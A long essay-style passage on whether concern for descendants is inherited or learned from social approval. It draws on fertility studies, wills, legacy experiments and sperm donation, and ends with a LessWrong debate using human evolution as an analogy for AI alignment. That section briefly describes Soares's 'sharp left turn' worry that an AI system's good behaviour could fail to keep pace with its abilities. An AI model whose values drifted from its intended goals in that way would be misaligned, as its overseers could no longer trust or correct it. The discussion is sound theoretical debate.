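In a long-established community, the effect of approval on family size is difficult to separate from the effects of money and inheritance. A sudden announcement by a respected leader is a better test because it changes only what earns approval.

In late 2007, Ilia II, the patriarch of the Georgian Orthodox Church, offered to personally baptise and become godfather to any third or later child of a married Orthodox couple. Almost 90 per cent of Georgians belong to his Church, and many revered him. The baptisms took place several times a year in Tbilisi's cathedral. He had more than 40,000 godchildren when he died, according to The Tablet's *Georgian patriarch leaves uncertain legacy after 49-year reign*.

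Births rose soon after the offer, and the Institute for Family Studies' *In Georgia, a Religiously-Inspired Baby Boom?* argued that the patriarch was responsible. Seung-Hun Chung, Neha Deopa and colleagues later supported this claim in *Religiously Inspired Baby Boom* (2025). They compared Georgia's birth rate with that of a weighted combination of other countries that had resembled it before 2007, and Georgian women who could benefit from the offer with those who couldn't because of their religion, ethnicity or marital status. They estimated that the offer raised national fertility by 17 per cent, or 0.3 children per woman. Among married Orthodox women, the annual chance of a birth rose by 3.5 percentage points, and the chance of a third birth rose by 0.8 points, or 80 per cent.

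Lanchava's *Does Religious Activity Affect Childbearing Decisions?* compares survey data on Orthodox and non-Orthodox Georgians from before and after the offer, and reaches a different conclusion. ISET Policy Institute's *Did the Patriarch Cause a Baby Boom in Georgia?* reports that the estimated effect on all births was virtually zero. The estimate for third and later births was negative, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Because so few Georgians are not Orthodox, the comparison group may have been too small to reveal a moderate effect.

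The larger estimate also has a problem, because the children the patriarch baptised can account for less than half of a 17 per cent rise in births. The Catholic Herald put his baptisms at about 5.8 per cent of Georgian births over ten years. Even if none of those children would have been born without his offer, they would have raised births by only about 6 per cent. Chung and colleagues' own figures also suggest that third births made up less than a quarter of the increase among married Orthodox women.

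These numbers could be consistent if couples who hoped for a third child had their first two sooner, or if the offer raised the standing of parents in general. Chung and colleagues found that marriages also increased and that women reported fewer abortions. But something unrelated to the offer may also have raised births.

It is also unclear whether couples had more children or just had them earlier, a question raised in the University of Puget Sound's *Patriarchs, Proclamations and Procreation, or What Professors Do on Their Sabbaticals* (2020). Either way, the share of Georgians aged 65 or over has continued to rise, reaching about a sixth by the mid-2020s (ISET Policy Institute, 2026). The patriarch's death in March 2026 provides another test. If couples had third children partly for the honour of having him as godfather, third births should fall unless his successor makes a similar offer.

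Bassi and Rasul (2017), in *Persuasion*, studied a shorter intervention, Pope John Paul II's visit to Brazil in October 1991. His speeches included messages about contraception and family life. By chance, interviewers were conducting a health survey in the north-east of the country before, during and after the visit, so they could compare women's answers from week to week. The share of women who intended to use contraception fell by more than 40 per cent from its level before the visit, and the frequency of unprotected sex rose by about 30 per cent.

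Some women may have told interviewers what they thought a good Catholic should say. Later birth records suggest that behaviour changed too, but much less than intentions. About nine months after the visit, births rose by an amount equal to 1.6 per cent of a year's total. Bassi and Rasul found that women had children earlier but did not have more of them in the long run.

This fits the idea that people learn from approval, since the pope's visit lasted ten days while Brazil's soap operas kept airing every evening. A lasting effect would be more plausible in Georgia, where the patriarch renewed his offer at each mass baptism. But there is still only weak evidence that approval alone can increase the number of children people have over their lifetimes.

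### Monks whose brothers have more children

A norm against having children can leave a family with more descendants if only some of its members follow it. Until recently, many Tibetan parents sent a young son to a monastery to become a celibate monk for life. For *Religious Celibacy Brings Inclusive Fitness Benefits* (2022), Micheletti and colleagues interviewed 530 households in 21 villages in Gansu, western China. Families there herd yaks and goats, grow crops on small plots and pass most of their property to sons.

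Men with a monk for a brother had more children than men whose brothers were not celibate. They also owned more yaks, and their wives tended to start having children earlier. Sisters of monks gained little or nothing. This is most likely because brothers compete for their parents' land and animals, and a monk gives up his claim. Parents of a monk also had more grandchildren, even though the monk himself had no children.

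Hamilton's rule shows why the monk and his parents might disagree about this arrangement. He is half as closely related to his brothers' children as to his own, so if he would otherwise have had two children, his inclusive fitness rises only if his brothers have more than four extra children because he became a monk. His parents are equally related to all their grandchildren, so they gain if his brothers have more than two. With three extra children, his parents gain and he loses. Micheletti and colleagues also found, using a mathematical model, that selection can favour celibacy for a minority of sons if the parents decide, but not if the sons decide for themselves.

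The study's interviews cannot easily rule out family wealth as the explanation. Richer families may have been more willing to spare a son, and his brothers might have had more yaks and children even if he had stayed at home. The researchers would need to know how wealthy the families were before he left.

If the effect is real, it fits both the direct genetic and the cultural selection accounts. Natural selection could have favoured parents willing to send a son away, or the custom could have lasted because families that followed it did well. Parents usually gave religious reasons, and a monk brought the family respect, so they needn't have thought about grandchildren. The Shakers could not benefit this way, because when a whole family joined, no brothers were left to have more children.

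### What spreads and what leaves descendants

The monks' families suggest that celibacy can increase genetic fitness, but a norm can also spread while reducing it, as the norm of small families has. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, makes the difference clear. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = [cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)] / w̄

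z is 1 if a person holds a norm and 0 if not, and z̄ is the share of people who hold it. Cultural fitness, w, is the number of people in the next generation who learn from a person, and w̄ is its average. The covariance, cov(w, z), is positive if people who hold the norm teach more people than others do. E(wΔz) measures the effect of learners who end up with a different norm from their teacher's.

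In a hypothetical population of 100 adults, 20 are celibate teachers and 80 are parents. The parents form 40 couples, who average 2.5 children per couple and have 100 children in total. Thirty of the children adopt celibacy from the teachers, and 70 follow their parents. The teachers' average cultural fitness is therefore 30/20 = 1.5, and the parents' is 70/80 = 0.875. Average fitness across the population is 1, and everyone copies faithfully, so Δz is zero. The covariance between celibacy and fitness is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the share of people who are celibate rises by 0.1, from 20 to 30 per cent.

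Genetic fitness gives the opposite result. If we credit each parent with half of every child, parents average 1.25 children and the celibate teachers have none, so the covariance between celibacy and genetic fitness is −0.2. If children could learn only from their parents, celibacy would fall from 20 per cent to zero in one generation.

El Mouden and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural Transmission and the Evolution of Human Behaviour*, used the Price equation to show that cultural selection favours cultural fitness, which need not match genetic fitness. They argue that when the two conflict, genetic selection should favour people who are less susceptible to the cultural norm.

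In *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson argues that someone might help to make the colour purple more popular, but purple will eventually decline if the other traits and habits that led them to promote it reproduce less than their rivals. The celibate teachers likewise depend on other people to have children, because if almost everyone followed their example, there would soon be nobody left to teach.

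Vertical transmission brings cultural and genetic fitness closer together. In *Cultural inclusive fitness?*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch considers the extreme case in which people learn only from their biological parents and take a random sample of their parents' beliefs. Cultural selection then works much as genetic selection does, and Hamilton's rule applies with r as cultural relatedness, a measure of how similar people's norms are. Even then, two people may share many norms but few genes. A Haredi donor to a loan fund might help an unrelated couple buy a flat and raise seven children, which would spread the norm of having a large family but not the donor's genes.

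The Amish come close to this case because they have few converts. With six children per woman, each parent has a genetic fitness of 6/2 = 3, but a cultural fitness of 2.55 because 15 per cent of the children leave. A son who leaves may still have children, who will be as closely related to his parents as any other grandchildren. Yet his parents are supposed to shun him if he left after baptism. Shunning may help the church keep its other young people, even if the parents lose contact with their grandchildren.

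## Wills, names and being remembered: concern for what follows one's death

People who write a will make plans whose results they will never hear about, whereas Amish parents who shun a son may still hear news of his children. Wills may therefore be evidence of concern for lineage, even in people who have no children.

### How people divide an estate

*Human kin investment as a function of genetic relatedness and lineage* describes a 1987 study in which Smith, Kish and Crawford analysed 1,000 wills from British Columbia. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota Duluth, apparently describing the same study, give the sample as 552 men and 448 women from Vancouver.

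| Recipients | Share of the estates |
|---|---|
| Spouses and relatives of all kinds | 92.3% |
| Children (r = 1/2) | 38.6% |
| Siblings (r = 1/2) | 7.9% |
| Relatives with r = 1/4, such as grandchildren and nieces | 8% |
| Relatives with r = 1/8, such as first cousins | Under 1% |

The shares fall as relatedness falls, but relatedness doesn't explain everything. About 37 per cent of the total didn't go to blood relatives. Most of that presumably went to husbands and wives, and some of their share would have reached the couple's children later.

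Children also received almost five times as much as siblings, who are just as closely related to the person who died. The slides attribute this to reproductive value, roughly the number of children a person can still expect to have, which is usually higher for the children than for the siblings. Affection for a child one has raised would produce the same difference, and so would a custom of leaving property to one's children.

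Men tended to leave everything to their wives, while women more often specified how to divide the estate among their heirs. According to the slides, this may be because a widower is more likely than a widow to remarry and spend the money on a new spouse and her children. But wives usually outlive their husbands, so many of the women may already have been widows.

These totals combine people with and without children. Suppose all estates are the same size, 80 people in 100 have children and leave their siblings nothing, and the other 20 are childless and leave their siblings 40 per cent. Siblings then receive 8 per cent overall, about what they received in Vancouver. They would also receive 8 per cent overall if everyone left them 8 per cent, so we can't tell from the totals which happened.

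The wills of childless people would therefore be a better test. If inherited feelings for kin guide these bequests, most of the money should go to siblings, nieces and nephews. If childless people mainly want their name or work to last, more should go to colleges, churches and causes. A custom of keeping property in the family would also favour nephews, so researchers would need to compare places with different customs.

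*Lineage, Sex, and Wealth as Moderators of Kin Investment* (2008) analysed more than 1,000 British Columbian wills and found that shares dropped more steeply from children to grandchildren than from siblings to nieces and nephews. Perhaps people trust their children to provide for the grandchildren. Most of the money in the Vancouver wills went to people the writer had probably lived with, so a typical will may reflect attachment more than concern for a family line.

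Clignet, a sociologist who studied American estates, lists three motives behind wills: efficiency, reciprocity and "ascriptive justice", or giving people what they are due because of who they are. A father who leaves more to the daughter who nursed him is acting from reciprocity. If he leaves all his children equal shares, including the son who never visited, he is following a norm about what parents owe their children. Neither motive requires him to care what happens to the family in a hundred years.

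### Wanting to be remembered and wanting to do good

In an interview with Vail (2022), *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations*, the psychologist Syropoulos distinguishes wanting to be remembered from wanting one's actions to benefit others after one's death, whether or not anyone remembers who was responsible. He and his colleagues measured each motive with four statements that people rated from 1 to 10, and found that the two were distinct.

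People with a strong wish to do lasting good reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, whether or not others could see it. Those with a strong wish to be remembered reported more of it when others could see it but less when they couldn't.

The second result fits the social reinforcement account, since these people did what might earn them credit. It fits poorly, though, with the idea that imagined approval rewards people much as real approval does. If picturing grateful descendants were rewarding enough, people who longed to be remembered should also have saved energy in private. The wish to do good unseen could be an acquired incentive that began with approval and no longer needs it. But these are correlations between self-reports, so they can't show where either motive came from.

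Some people say they would give up a great deal for a good name after death. New Scientist describes a hypothetical choice between two lives, devised by Brett Waggoner of the University of Otago. The first is loving and comfortable, but after you die a terrible revelation, perhaps a false one, makes everyone despise you. The second is hard and obscure, but after you die people discover that you were a great artist. Waggoner found that some people choose the second life. They may be avoiding disgrace more than seeking fame, and they might not choose the hardship if they had to live it.

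### Giving up money for people in the future

Kimberly Wade-Benzoni of Duke University has tested what makes people give to those who come after them. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, describes an experiment she published in 2008. She gave university staff $7 each and asked how much they wanted to leave for the next participant, who would receive that amount plus 50 per cent. The staff left less if the next participant was coming in six months instead of the same day, and less for a student at another university than for a colleague.

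Wade-Benzoni (2006), in *Legacies, Immortality, and the Future*, had predicted that thoughts of death would reduce this reluctance. She reasoned that helping future people lets someone affect the world after they die, which satisfies a wish for immortality better than helping the living does. She and her colleagues tested the idea in *It's Only a Matter of Time* (2012). According to Herbert's *Legacy in Mind*, reminders of death reversed people's reluctance to share with future generations, and people were generous because they hoped to live on through them.

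People also seem to worry about harming those who come later. In *Leaving a legacy*, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky report six experiments in which people decided what to pass on to others. Those dividing burdens cared more about their legacy, felt more guilt and shame, and were more generous than those dividing benefits. We would expect guilt and shame if people imagine how others will judge them in the future, but someone can also feel guilty about harming a person who will never know.

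Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015), in *How Will I Be Remembered?*, tested whether thinking about one's legacy increases support for environmental causes. They first surveyed 245 Americans online and found that those who cared more about their legacy gave more to an environmental charity. In the main experiment, half of 312 other Americans first wrote a short essay about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, while the rest wrote nothing. Everyone then answered questions about climate change and decided how much of a $10 lottery prize they would give to the charity if they won.

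| Average | No essay | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for own legacy (1 to 6) | 4.19 | 4.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change (1 to 7) | 5.11 | 5.39 |
| Intention to act on it (1 to 6) | 2.73 | 3.05 |
| Donation from the $10 | $2.31 | $3.34 |

The differences are small to moderate, between about a quarter and just over a third of a standard deviation. Thoughts of being remembered may not have caused them. The instructions asked people to consider how they would have a positive impact on future generations, so the essay may have put them in a generous frame of mind. A fairer comparison would have had the other group write about how they help their friends. The rise in legacy concern also did not clearly account for the larger donations. No direct replication seems to have been published.

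Hurlstone and colleagues did find a similar effect in a game played by 180 people at an Australian university. Each member of a six-person group received $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least $120 in total, each member earned another $45. If it contributed less, the group had a 90 per cent chance of losing that bonus.

Nine groups in ten reached the target when the players would receive the $45 the next day, compared with two in ten when the money would go towards planting trees for future generations. In a third version, the money again went to trees, but the players read three messages during the game, about their own death, the helplessness of future people and the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. Seven groups in ten reached the target in that version.

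With so few groups, a gap as wide as that between two and seven would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The messages also stated outright that players had a duty to act on climate change, so some players may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But they played under pseudonyms, so they couldn't have been trying to impress one another by name. Contributions rose least after the message about death, so the result gives no special support to the idea that people give to feel immortal.

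Larger tests of similar exercises have been less encouraging. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tried eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent. But none of the eleven led people to do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several led them to do less. This suggests that such exercises change people's stated views more readily than their willingness to work for a cause, though it isn't a failed replication of Zaval's study, because the letter differed from the essay used there.

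### Do reminders of death make people want children?

According to terror management theory, people cope with knowing they are mortal by holding on to beliefs and achievements that seem likely to outlast them. Children might serve the same purpose. *From the Grave to the Cradle* (Wisman and Goldenberg, 2005) reports three studies in which men wanted more children after a reminder of death, but women didn't. The third study linked the women's response to concern about their careers. In a fourth, women also wanted more children after the reminder if the researchers had first emphasised that children and a career are compatible.

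A study of 872 students at the London School of Economics found a similar effect in men. Times Higher Education reports that young men who first answered questions about death wanted 2.52 children on average, compared with 2.29 for the others. Mathews (2010) also tested whether other unpleasant subjects had the same effect, in *From Grave to Cradle*. Questions about dental health had no effect, while questions about adult deaths again raised the number of children that men, but not women, considered ideal. Questions about child deaths gave unclear results. If the reminders had triggered an inherited tendency to compensate for danger by having more children, we might have expected child deaths to have the clearest effect.

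Other researchers have failed to find such effects. In a doctoral thesis, Virgo (2015) found that reminders of death did not change men's motivation to have children. In one experiment the reminders made women more likely to say they would have an abortion if they were pregnant, the opposite of what the theory predicts, but this effect did not appear in a second experiment. Pepper and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce an earlier finding that such reminders make people who grew up poor want children sooner and people who grew up wealthy want to wait. In 2019 Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues ran a preregistered replication of a much-cited terror management experiment and found no effect of thinking about death.

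The early studies on men agree, which is some reason to think the effect is real. But it is small, at most a quarter of a child among the London students, and was measured by what people said minutes after a questionnaire. It is too uncertain to support any explanation of why people want children.

Experiencing real deaths might matter more than being asked about death. *Life Course Timing of Mortality Exposure and Fertility Behavior* cites research linking bereavement and exposure to homicide with wanting more children or having them earlier, though poverty could contribute to both. Disasters can have the opposite effect. Before an earthquake, 36.5 per cent of the women in *The relationship between death distress and fertility intentions in married women* had intended to have a child within three years. More than half of these women changed their plans afterwards, and the study links such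 changes with postponement. An earthquake also destroys homes and jobs, so it is a poor test of how thoughts of death alone affect plans to have children.

### Books, firms and causes in place of children

People can also hope to live on through something other than children. *The Legacy Motive* (2015) discusses how people use the organisations they belong to to do this. A founder may want her firm to outlive her, and a scientist may hope that his students will continue his research. The respondents to Robin Hanson's polls, who ranked deep values above family, may have had a similar hope.

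In four studies with 3,656 participants, Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025, *The Andrew Carnegie Effect*) found that people who had considered how their lives would affect future generations allocated more of their wealth to charities and other collective causes, and less to family. If concern for legacy were an extension of parental care, we would expect thinking about legacy to make people favour their children. But the phrase "future generations" may have led participants to think of society as a whole, and they might divide their wealth differently in a real will.

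A book can keep a person's memory alive better than a child can. A descendant ten generations later inherits on average about a thousandth of a person's genes and is unlikely to know that person's name, while a book that people still read remains entirely its author's work. But a book does not pass on its author's genes, so people who are content to leave a book instead of children evidently want something other than genetic descendants.

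A defender of the direct genetic account could reply that these wishes are by-products of motives that once helped people raise children. An author who has worked on a manuscript for ten years may feel protective of it, much as a parent does of a child. Parental feeling is a less plausible motive for a donor who pays for a hospital wing he will never enter. Love of fame is more plausible, since a good reputation would have brought our ancestors allies and partners. But the desire for fame, like the desire for approval, is a general motive that isn't specific to offspring.

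In Wisman and Goldenberg's fourth study, telling women that they could have both a career and children made them want more children. Their other results on women seem to suggest that a career can stand in for children, but if it had satisfied the wish to leave something behind, hearing that they could have both shouldn't have had this effect. The women may have seen children and careers as competing for their time rather than as two ways to meet the same need. A better test would be to follow people who learn that they can't have children and see whether they devote more time and money to works or causes than similar people who become parents.

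Approval better explains which substitute people choose. A scholar's colleagues admire lasting discoveries, while a farmer's neighbours admire a family that keeps its land, so each could learn to want what earns admiration. A childless Japanese householder could learn to want an adopted heir in the same way.

Social approval doesn't explain why so many communities praise people who leave something behind. Those who benefit from bequests have a reason to encourage them. Children gain if everyone believes that a good parent leaves them the house. A university gains by naming a hall after a donor, because the donor enjoys the honour while alive and the name shows students that the university remembers its benefactors. The university can also spend part of the donation on attracting more donors. A norm of leaving money to institutions could spread this way even if the donors had no descendants,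 because the institutions would teach it to other people's children.

This version of the cultural selection account needs historical evidence that colleges or charities which honoured their dead donors outlasted similar ones that did not. A change in what people honour could test the role of approval. When a university removes a donor's name from a building because later generations condemn how he made his money, living donors learn that future generations may not be grateful to them either. Donors who want to be remembered should then become less willing to leave money for a building, while those who only want to do good should give as much as before.

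## Sperm donation and the dispute over what evolution taught humans to want

Sperm donation can produce far more genetic descendants than marriage, but the children usually grow up in other families under other names. dynomight mentions a Dutch man who may have fathered 1,000 children as a donor. AI alignment researchers use sperm donation as an example when they argue about what natural selection led people to want, and their argument depends partly on why people care about lineage.

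The psychologist Steven Pinker used the same example to explain that people don't literally try to copy their genes. In a passage quoted in the Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *Top 20 Steven Pinker Quotes*, he wrote that if they did, "men would line up outside sperm banks" and women would pay to have their eggs given to infertile couples. In a comment on Soares's post *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, TekhneMakre similarly pointed out that sperm banks pay donors, whereas men who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible would pay the banks.

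### Sperm banks reject most applicants

Another commenter, Martin Randall, replied that the example is weaker than it looks. He said sperm banks accept 1 to 10 per cent of applicants, and customers then pass over many of those accepted. Donors also have to donate regularly and abstain from orgasm between donations, which doesn't help them find a partner. Randall gave no source for his figures, so they are only a rough guide.

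Even the lowest acceptance rate would not deter a man who wanted descendants above all. Suppose a bank accepts 1 per cent of applicants, half of the accepted men attract no customers, and the other half father 20 children each. An applicant would father 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.1 children on average, for far less than a tenth of the effort of raising a child. If the bank accepted 10 per cent, the average would be one child. The rejection rate helps explain why few men become donors, but not why more men don't apply. TekhneMakre asked what fraction of men had even had their sperm tested.

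Women could have more genetic children too. Ben Pace guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children if other women carried the pregnancies, and that a few could have tens of thousands. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that people would condemn a woman who hired surrogates on this scale and might shun her children after her death. Her objection is fair when applied to hiring hundreds of surrogates, but weaker when applied to ordinary donation, which many people regard as generous.

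Thomas Kwa added that a woman who wanted to maximise her inclusive fitness would also urge her male relatives to donate sperm. Few women seem to have considered this. If a woman's brother fathered 100 children through a sperm bank, those nieces and nephews, with r = 1/4 for each, would add as much to her inclusive fitness as 50 children of her own (100 × 1/4 = 50 × 1/2), and she wouldn't have to raise any of them.

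Donating sperm does little to satisfy any of the four dispositions, because the donor gets no baby to care for, no relative he knows to help, no child to bring up and no heir to his name. The example is consistent with the direct genetic account, since an inherited attraction to babies wouldn't lead anyone to donate sperm. But it counts against the stronger claim that people inherit a wish for genetic descendants as such.

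Researchers could test the stronger claim by checking whether the men who care most about their family line are also the most eager to donate sperm. If these men care about genetic descent, they should be. If they care about a family with a name, a home and shared memories, they may be less eager than other men, because the children would belong to someone else's family.

### Soares's argument

Soares uses two thought experiments in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. In the first, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of scenery and art with calculations that serve your fitness better, and promises to make up for any loss of attractiveness to partners. In the second, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A person who wanted only inclusive fitness would accept both offers. Soares would refuse the first and expects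 most people to find the second abhorrent.

Soares concludes that selection for fitness did not produce minds that pursue fitness. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, he applied the idea to AI. Apes eat because they are hungry, and they can't reason about fitness. Humans can, but they did not start eating and having sex for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms. Soares fears that an AI system's good behaviour could similarly fail to keep pace with a sudden improvement in its abilities, which he calls a "sharp left turn".

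He distinguishes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that humans regularly give up fitness for other things, which he hopes is uncontroversial. The second is that the future would go badly if AI systems valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, which he accepts is more debatable. Sperm banks are good evidence for the first claim but have little bearing on the second.

Tekofsky disputed even the first claim. She knows people who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their children, and she described humans as mediocre fitness maximisers in an environment that is changing too fast for them. Rob Bensinger suggested checking how parents react to the idea of raising many poor children with few options in order to have more descendants. A fitness maximiser would at least be strongly tempted. Parents who recoil from the idea want their children to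 be happy as well as numerous.

### Pope's reply: evolution could shape only rewards and learning

Quintin Pope, who also writes about AI alignment, agrees that people don't pursue fitness, but he thinks the reason is specific to evolution. He describes human evolution as two-level optimisation. Evolution slowly shapes the genes that influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and each person then forms values and behaviour more quickly by learning. In his comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when you can change only the shape of its fuselage before take-off.

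In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), Pope estimates how much faster learning is than selection. If a brain makes two small changes a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while the species goes through one round of selection. Pope calculates that even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. The comparison is crude, because nobody knows how to weigh a change in a brain against a change in gene frequencies. But the fall in birth rates over two generations shows that culture can move much faster than genes.

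Pope also argues that our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness. A learner cannot come to value something it cannot represent, so selection could not have favoured rewards that would lead people to value fitness. The effects of an action on someone's inclusive fitness can also take generations to appear, so that person would rarely learn from them.

Soares's example of condoms suggests that humans acquired their motives long ago and then took them into a world where those motives work badly. Pope instead thinks that people born today start with much the same innate rewards as people in the distant past but learn from different experiences. If he is right, children who grow up among people who prize large families should learn to want large families. The Haredim fit this prediction, since their families grew while birth rates fell in most of the world.

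### Whether our ancestors had an idea of descendants

James Payor, another participant in the discussion of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, objected that our ancestors did have relevant concepts, such as the "multitude of my descendants" and the "power of my family". Selection might therefore have favoured people who cared about such things, even though nobody could define inclusive fitness until the twentieth century. Payor said that he held some of these values himself.

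Pope replied that these concepts are related to inclusive fitness but distinct from it, and that the difference determines how people respond to new opportunities such as sperm banks. He added that people are indeed more likely to value the concepts their ancestors had. The table shows how much four possible aims would differ in practice.

| What a man values | Fifty children by sperm donation | An able adopted heir, unrelated to him | Two rich children instead of four poor ones |
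|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness | Excellent | No use, unless the heir helps his relatives | Worse, unless the two have more than twice as many children each |
| The multitude of his descendants | Excellent, if children he never meets count | Helps only if adopted children count | Worse |
| The power of his family | Little use, because they belong to other families | Good | Probably better |
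| The survival of his family name | No use | Good | Slightly riskier |

The behaviour described in earlier sections mostly fits the bottom two rows. Japanese houses adopted able outsiders, and smaller Swedish families had fewer descendants, but in better social positions. Even a man who speaks of his bloodline may not be concerned with passing on his genes. If every couple in a family has one son and one daughter, a man has 32 descendants in the fifth generation, but only two of them inherit his surname through the male line. If he cares only about those two, he is ignoring the other 30.

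Tekofsky, who considers herself close to a fitness maximiser, described something similar. She identifies strongly with a family "strain" that runs through several generations, but she doesn't regard her mediocre eyesight as part of it. Genes for that eyesight would count towards her inclusive fitness as much as any others. She seems to value an idea of her family that includes only some of its inherited traits.

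It is harder to establish what ancestral people thought. The *Mencius* and the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply show that some people thought about posterity more than two thousand years ago, but both come from farming societies, where families had land to pass on. Foragers surely recognised their grandchildren, but the patchy evidence of ancestor worship among recent foragers suggests that many did not think much about descendants they would never meet.

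Even if people had the concept of posterity, selection could have favored a desire for it only if they differed genetically in how much they cared about it, and those who cared more left more surviving descendants. For most of human history, a general attachment to the children around them may have led people to do nearly everything that helped their descendants survive. A forager who fed his children and grandchildren because he loved them would have gained little from also wanting many descendants.

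Payor's objection nevertheless makes concern for lineage the best test of Pope's argument. The idea of one's family continuing after one's death is abstract, but at least some ancestral people could have had it, and it was related to their genetic success. Care for a baby can't test the argument, because genes could attach a reward to a baby's smell and cries. Inclusive fitness can't test it either, because ancestral people didn't have the concept. If selection gave people an inherited wish for their family to continue, it attached a reward to an idea each person had to learn. If people want this only because others approve of it, Pope's account of the limits on selection could still be right.

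Introspection can't distinguish between these possibilities. Payor may be right that he values his family's power, but he would feel the same way whether he inherited the wish or learned it. People's beliefs about what they value can also change what they value. Alex Flint pointed out that many young adults wrongly believe they care about money above all, and over their lives they act more and more as if they do. A man who often hears that every man wants heirs might likewise come to want them.

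### Genes or something wider

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, questioned whether selection had a definite target that people could have missed. Commenting on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, he argued that the history of selection is as compatible with spreading a person's genes as with spreading whatever patterns make up that person, in DNA or any other medium. Throughout that history, nobody could have descendants without passing on DNA, so selection never separated the two targets.

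Turner's point is a good reply to Soares's question about whether parents care that their children have genomes. A couple who would love a child whose mind ran on a computer may not be departing from anything selection favoured, since no ancestral parent faced that choice. The point is weaker where people could pass on other patterns without passing on their genes. People in the past sometimes raised unrelated children, who learned their customs but did not carry their genes. Any gene that led parents to neglect their own children in favour of unrelated ones would have become rarer, however faithfully those children passed on the customs.

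A commenter called averros went further and claimed that human fitness makes no sense as a concept unless it includes culture. Averros argued that cultural change is faster than genetic change and closely linked to it, citing the match between the family trees of human populations and those of their languages. But that match shows only that children often get their genes and their language from the same people. Genetic and cultural success can also diverge, as the spread of small families shows, so we need to measure them separately.

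Combining the two measures would make the claim that people maximise fitness very hard to refute, since a father of ten and a celibate teacher would both count as successes. One participant who wanted to maximise both faced this difficulty when Flint asked which mattered. The participant replied, "I guess the answer is memetic", meaning the spread of ideas, but doubted that the two could be separated.

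Kaj Sotala's essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* rejects the idea that selection has a target. Thick fur raises an animal's fitness in a cold climate and lowers it in a hot one, so high fitness isn't a fixed property that selection could have built into the animal. On this view, selection can give people drives that served fitness in particular circumstances, and we should ask whether those drives still work. Concern for lineage is a good candidate for such a drive, but we can't tell from Sotala's argument whether it is inherited.

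### Tyre on social status

Eli Tyre argued in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that selection gave people a lasting desire for social status, which is an abstract goal. This may be the best analogy for an inherited concern for lineage. What counts as high status varies enormously between cultures, from military success to academic citations, yet people learn what counts where they live and may plan for decades to achieve it.

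Tyre contrasts status with sexual attraction. Men are attracted to visible features that once correlated with fertility, and learning that a woman is infertile doesn't make her less attractive to them. Tyre could not list similar signs for status, and people seek prestige even on internet forums where they never see one another's faces. If selection could produce a desire for something so abstract, we can't rule out a similar desire for lineage just because lineage is abstract.

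Byrnes, who proposed the idea of approval reward, doubts that people have a single concept of status. In a reply to Tyre, he imagined a boy, Bob, who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and later dreams of becoming a film star. An observer would say Bob wants status in both cases, but Bob may see no connection between the two wishes. To want both, he needs only some system in his brain that marks each imagined future as desirable. Byrnes thinks genes can make it rewarding to believe that other people like us, and that much of what we call status-seeking follows from this.

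He also explained that the same method would not work for inclusive fitness, because nobody can observe it until after the person has died. Approval reward starts with people whose feelings we can notice when we meet them, then extends to similar situations, such as praise from strangers online. In his later reply to Tyre, Byrnes concluded that the method works for certain social things but not for just any concept.

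Lineage seems to be closer to fitness in this respect, because a great-great-grandchild who hasn't been born has no feelings to notice. As the combined account predicts, approval reward could still lead people to value lineage indirectly if living relatives and neighbours value it.

Other commenters thought Tyre had chosen his target after seeing the result. They argued that selection favoured genes that spread, and that people can always find some pattern afterwards in what the resulting creatures want. One wrote that the hard part of aligning an AI system is choosing the pattern beforehand. Tyre had already wondered whether he was choosing his target after the fact. He agreed that evolution had failed at its own "alignment goal", but still thought it notable that a desire for something so abstract had survived such large changes in how people live.

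Another objection was that status can explain almost any choice after the fact. If a man spends the evening with friends, we can say he is strengthening his position among them, and if he works late, we can say he wants a promotion. One reply was that the idea still makes predictions, because only a few of the things a person could do would raise their status. But explanations of why people care about lineage can have the same fault. If we say that a man with six children wants descendants and a man with two wants successful descendants, then nothing a man did would count against an inherited wish for posterity.

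Another comment was that schools, armies and companies use ranks and ceremonies because people respond to them, so culture may have adapted to an existing desire for status. Norms about heirs could have adapted to that desire too, for example by honouring the founders of large families.

### dynomight's scores

Tyre's post prompted dynomight to consider the aims that usually lead people to have children. He took seven from a 2010 paper and rated how strongly modern people pursue each, with 10 meaning as strongly as in our evolutionary past. He says he made up the ratings.

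| Aim | dynomight's score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 |
| Food, water, warmth and other physical needs | 9.5 |
| Protecting oneself | 9 |
| Finding a mate | 8 |
| Keeping a mate | 8 |
| Parenting | 7 |
| Friends and family | 6 |

The average is 8.2, which dynomight considers remarkably high. But it gives every aim the same weight. If people lost all interest in parenting and the other scores stayed the same, the average would still be 7.2, although the species would eventually die out. The list also leaves out concern for lineage, so the scores do not show whether selection produced that concern.

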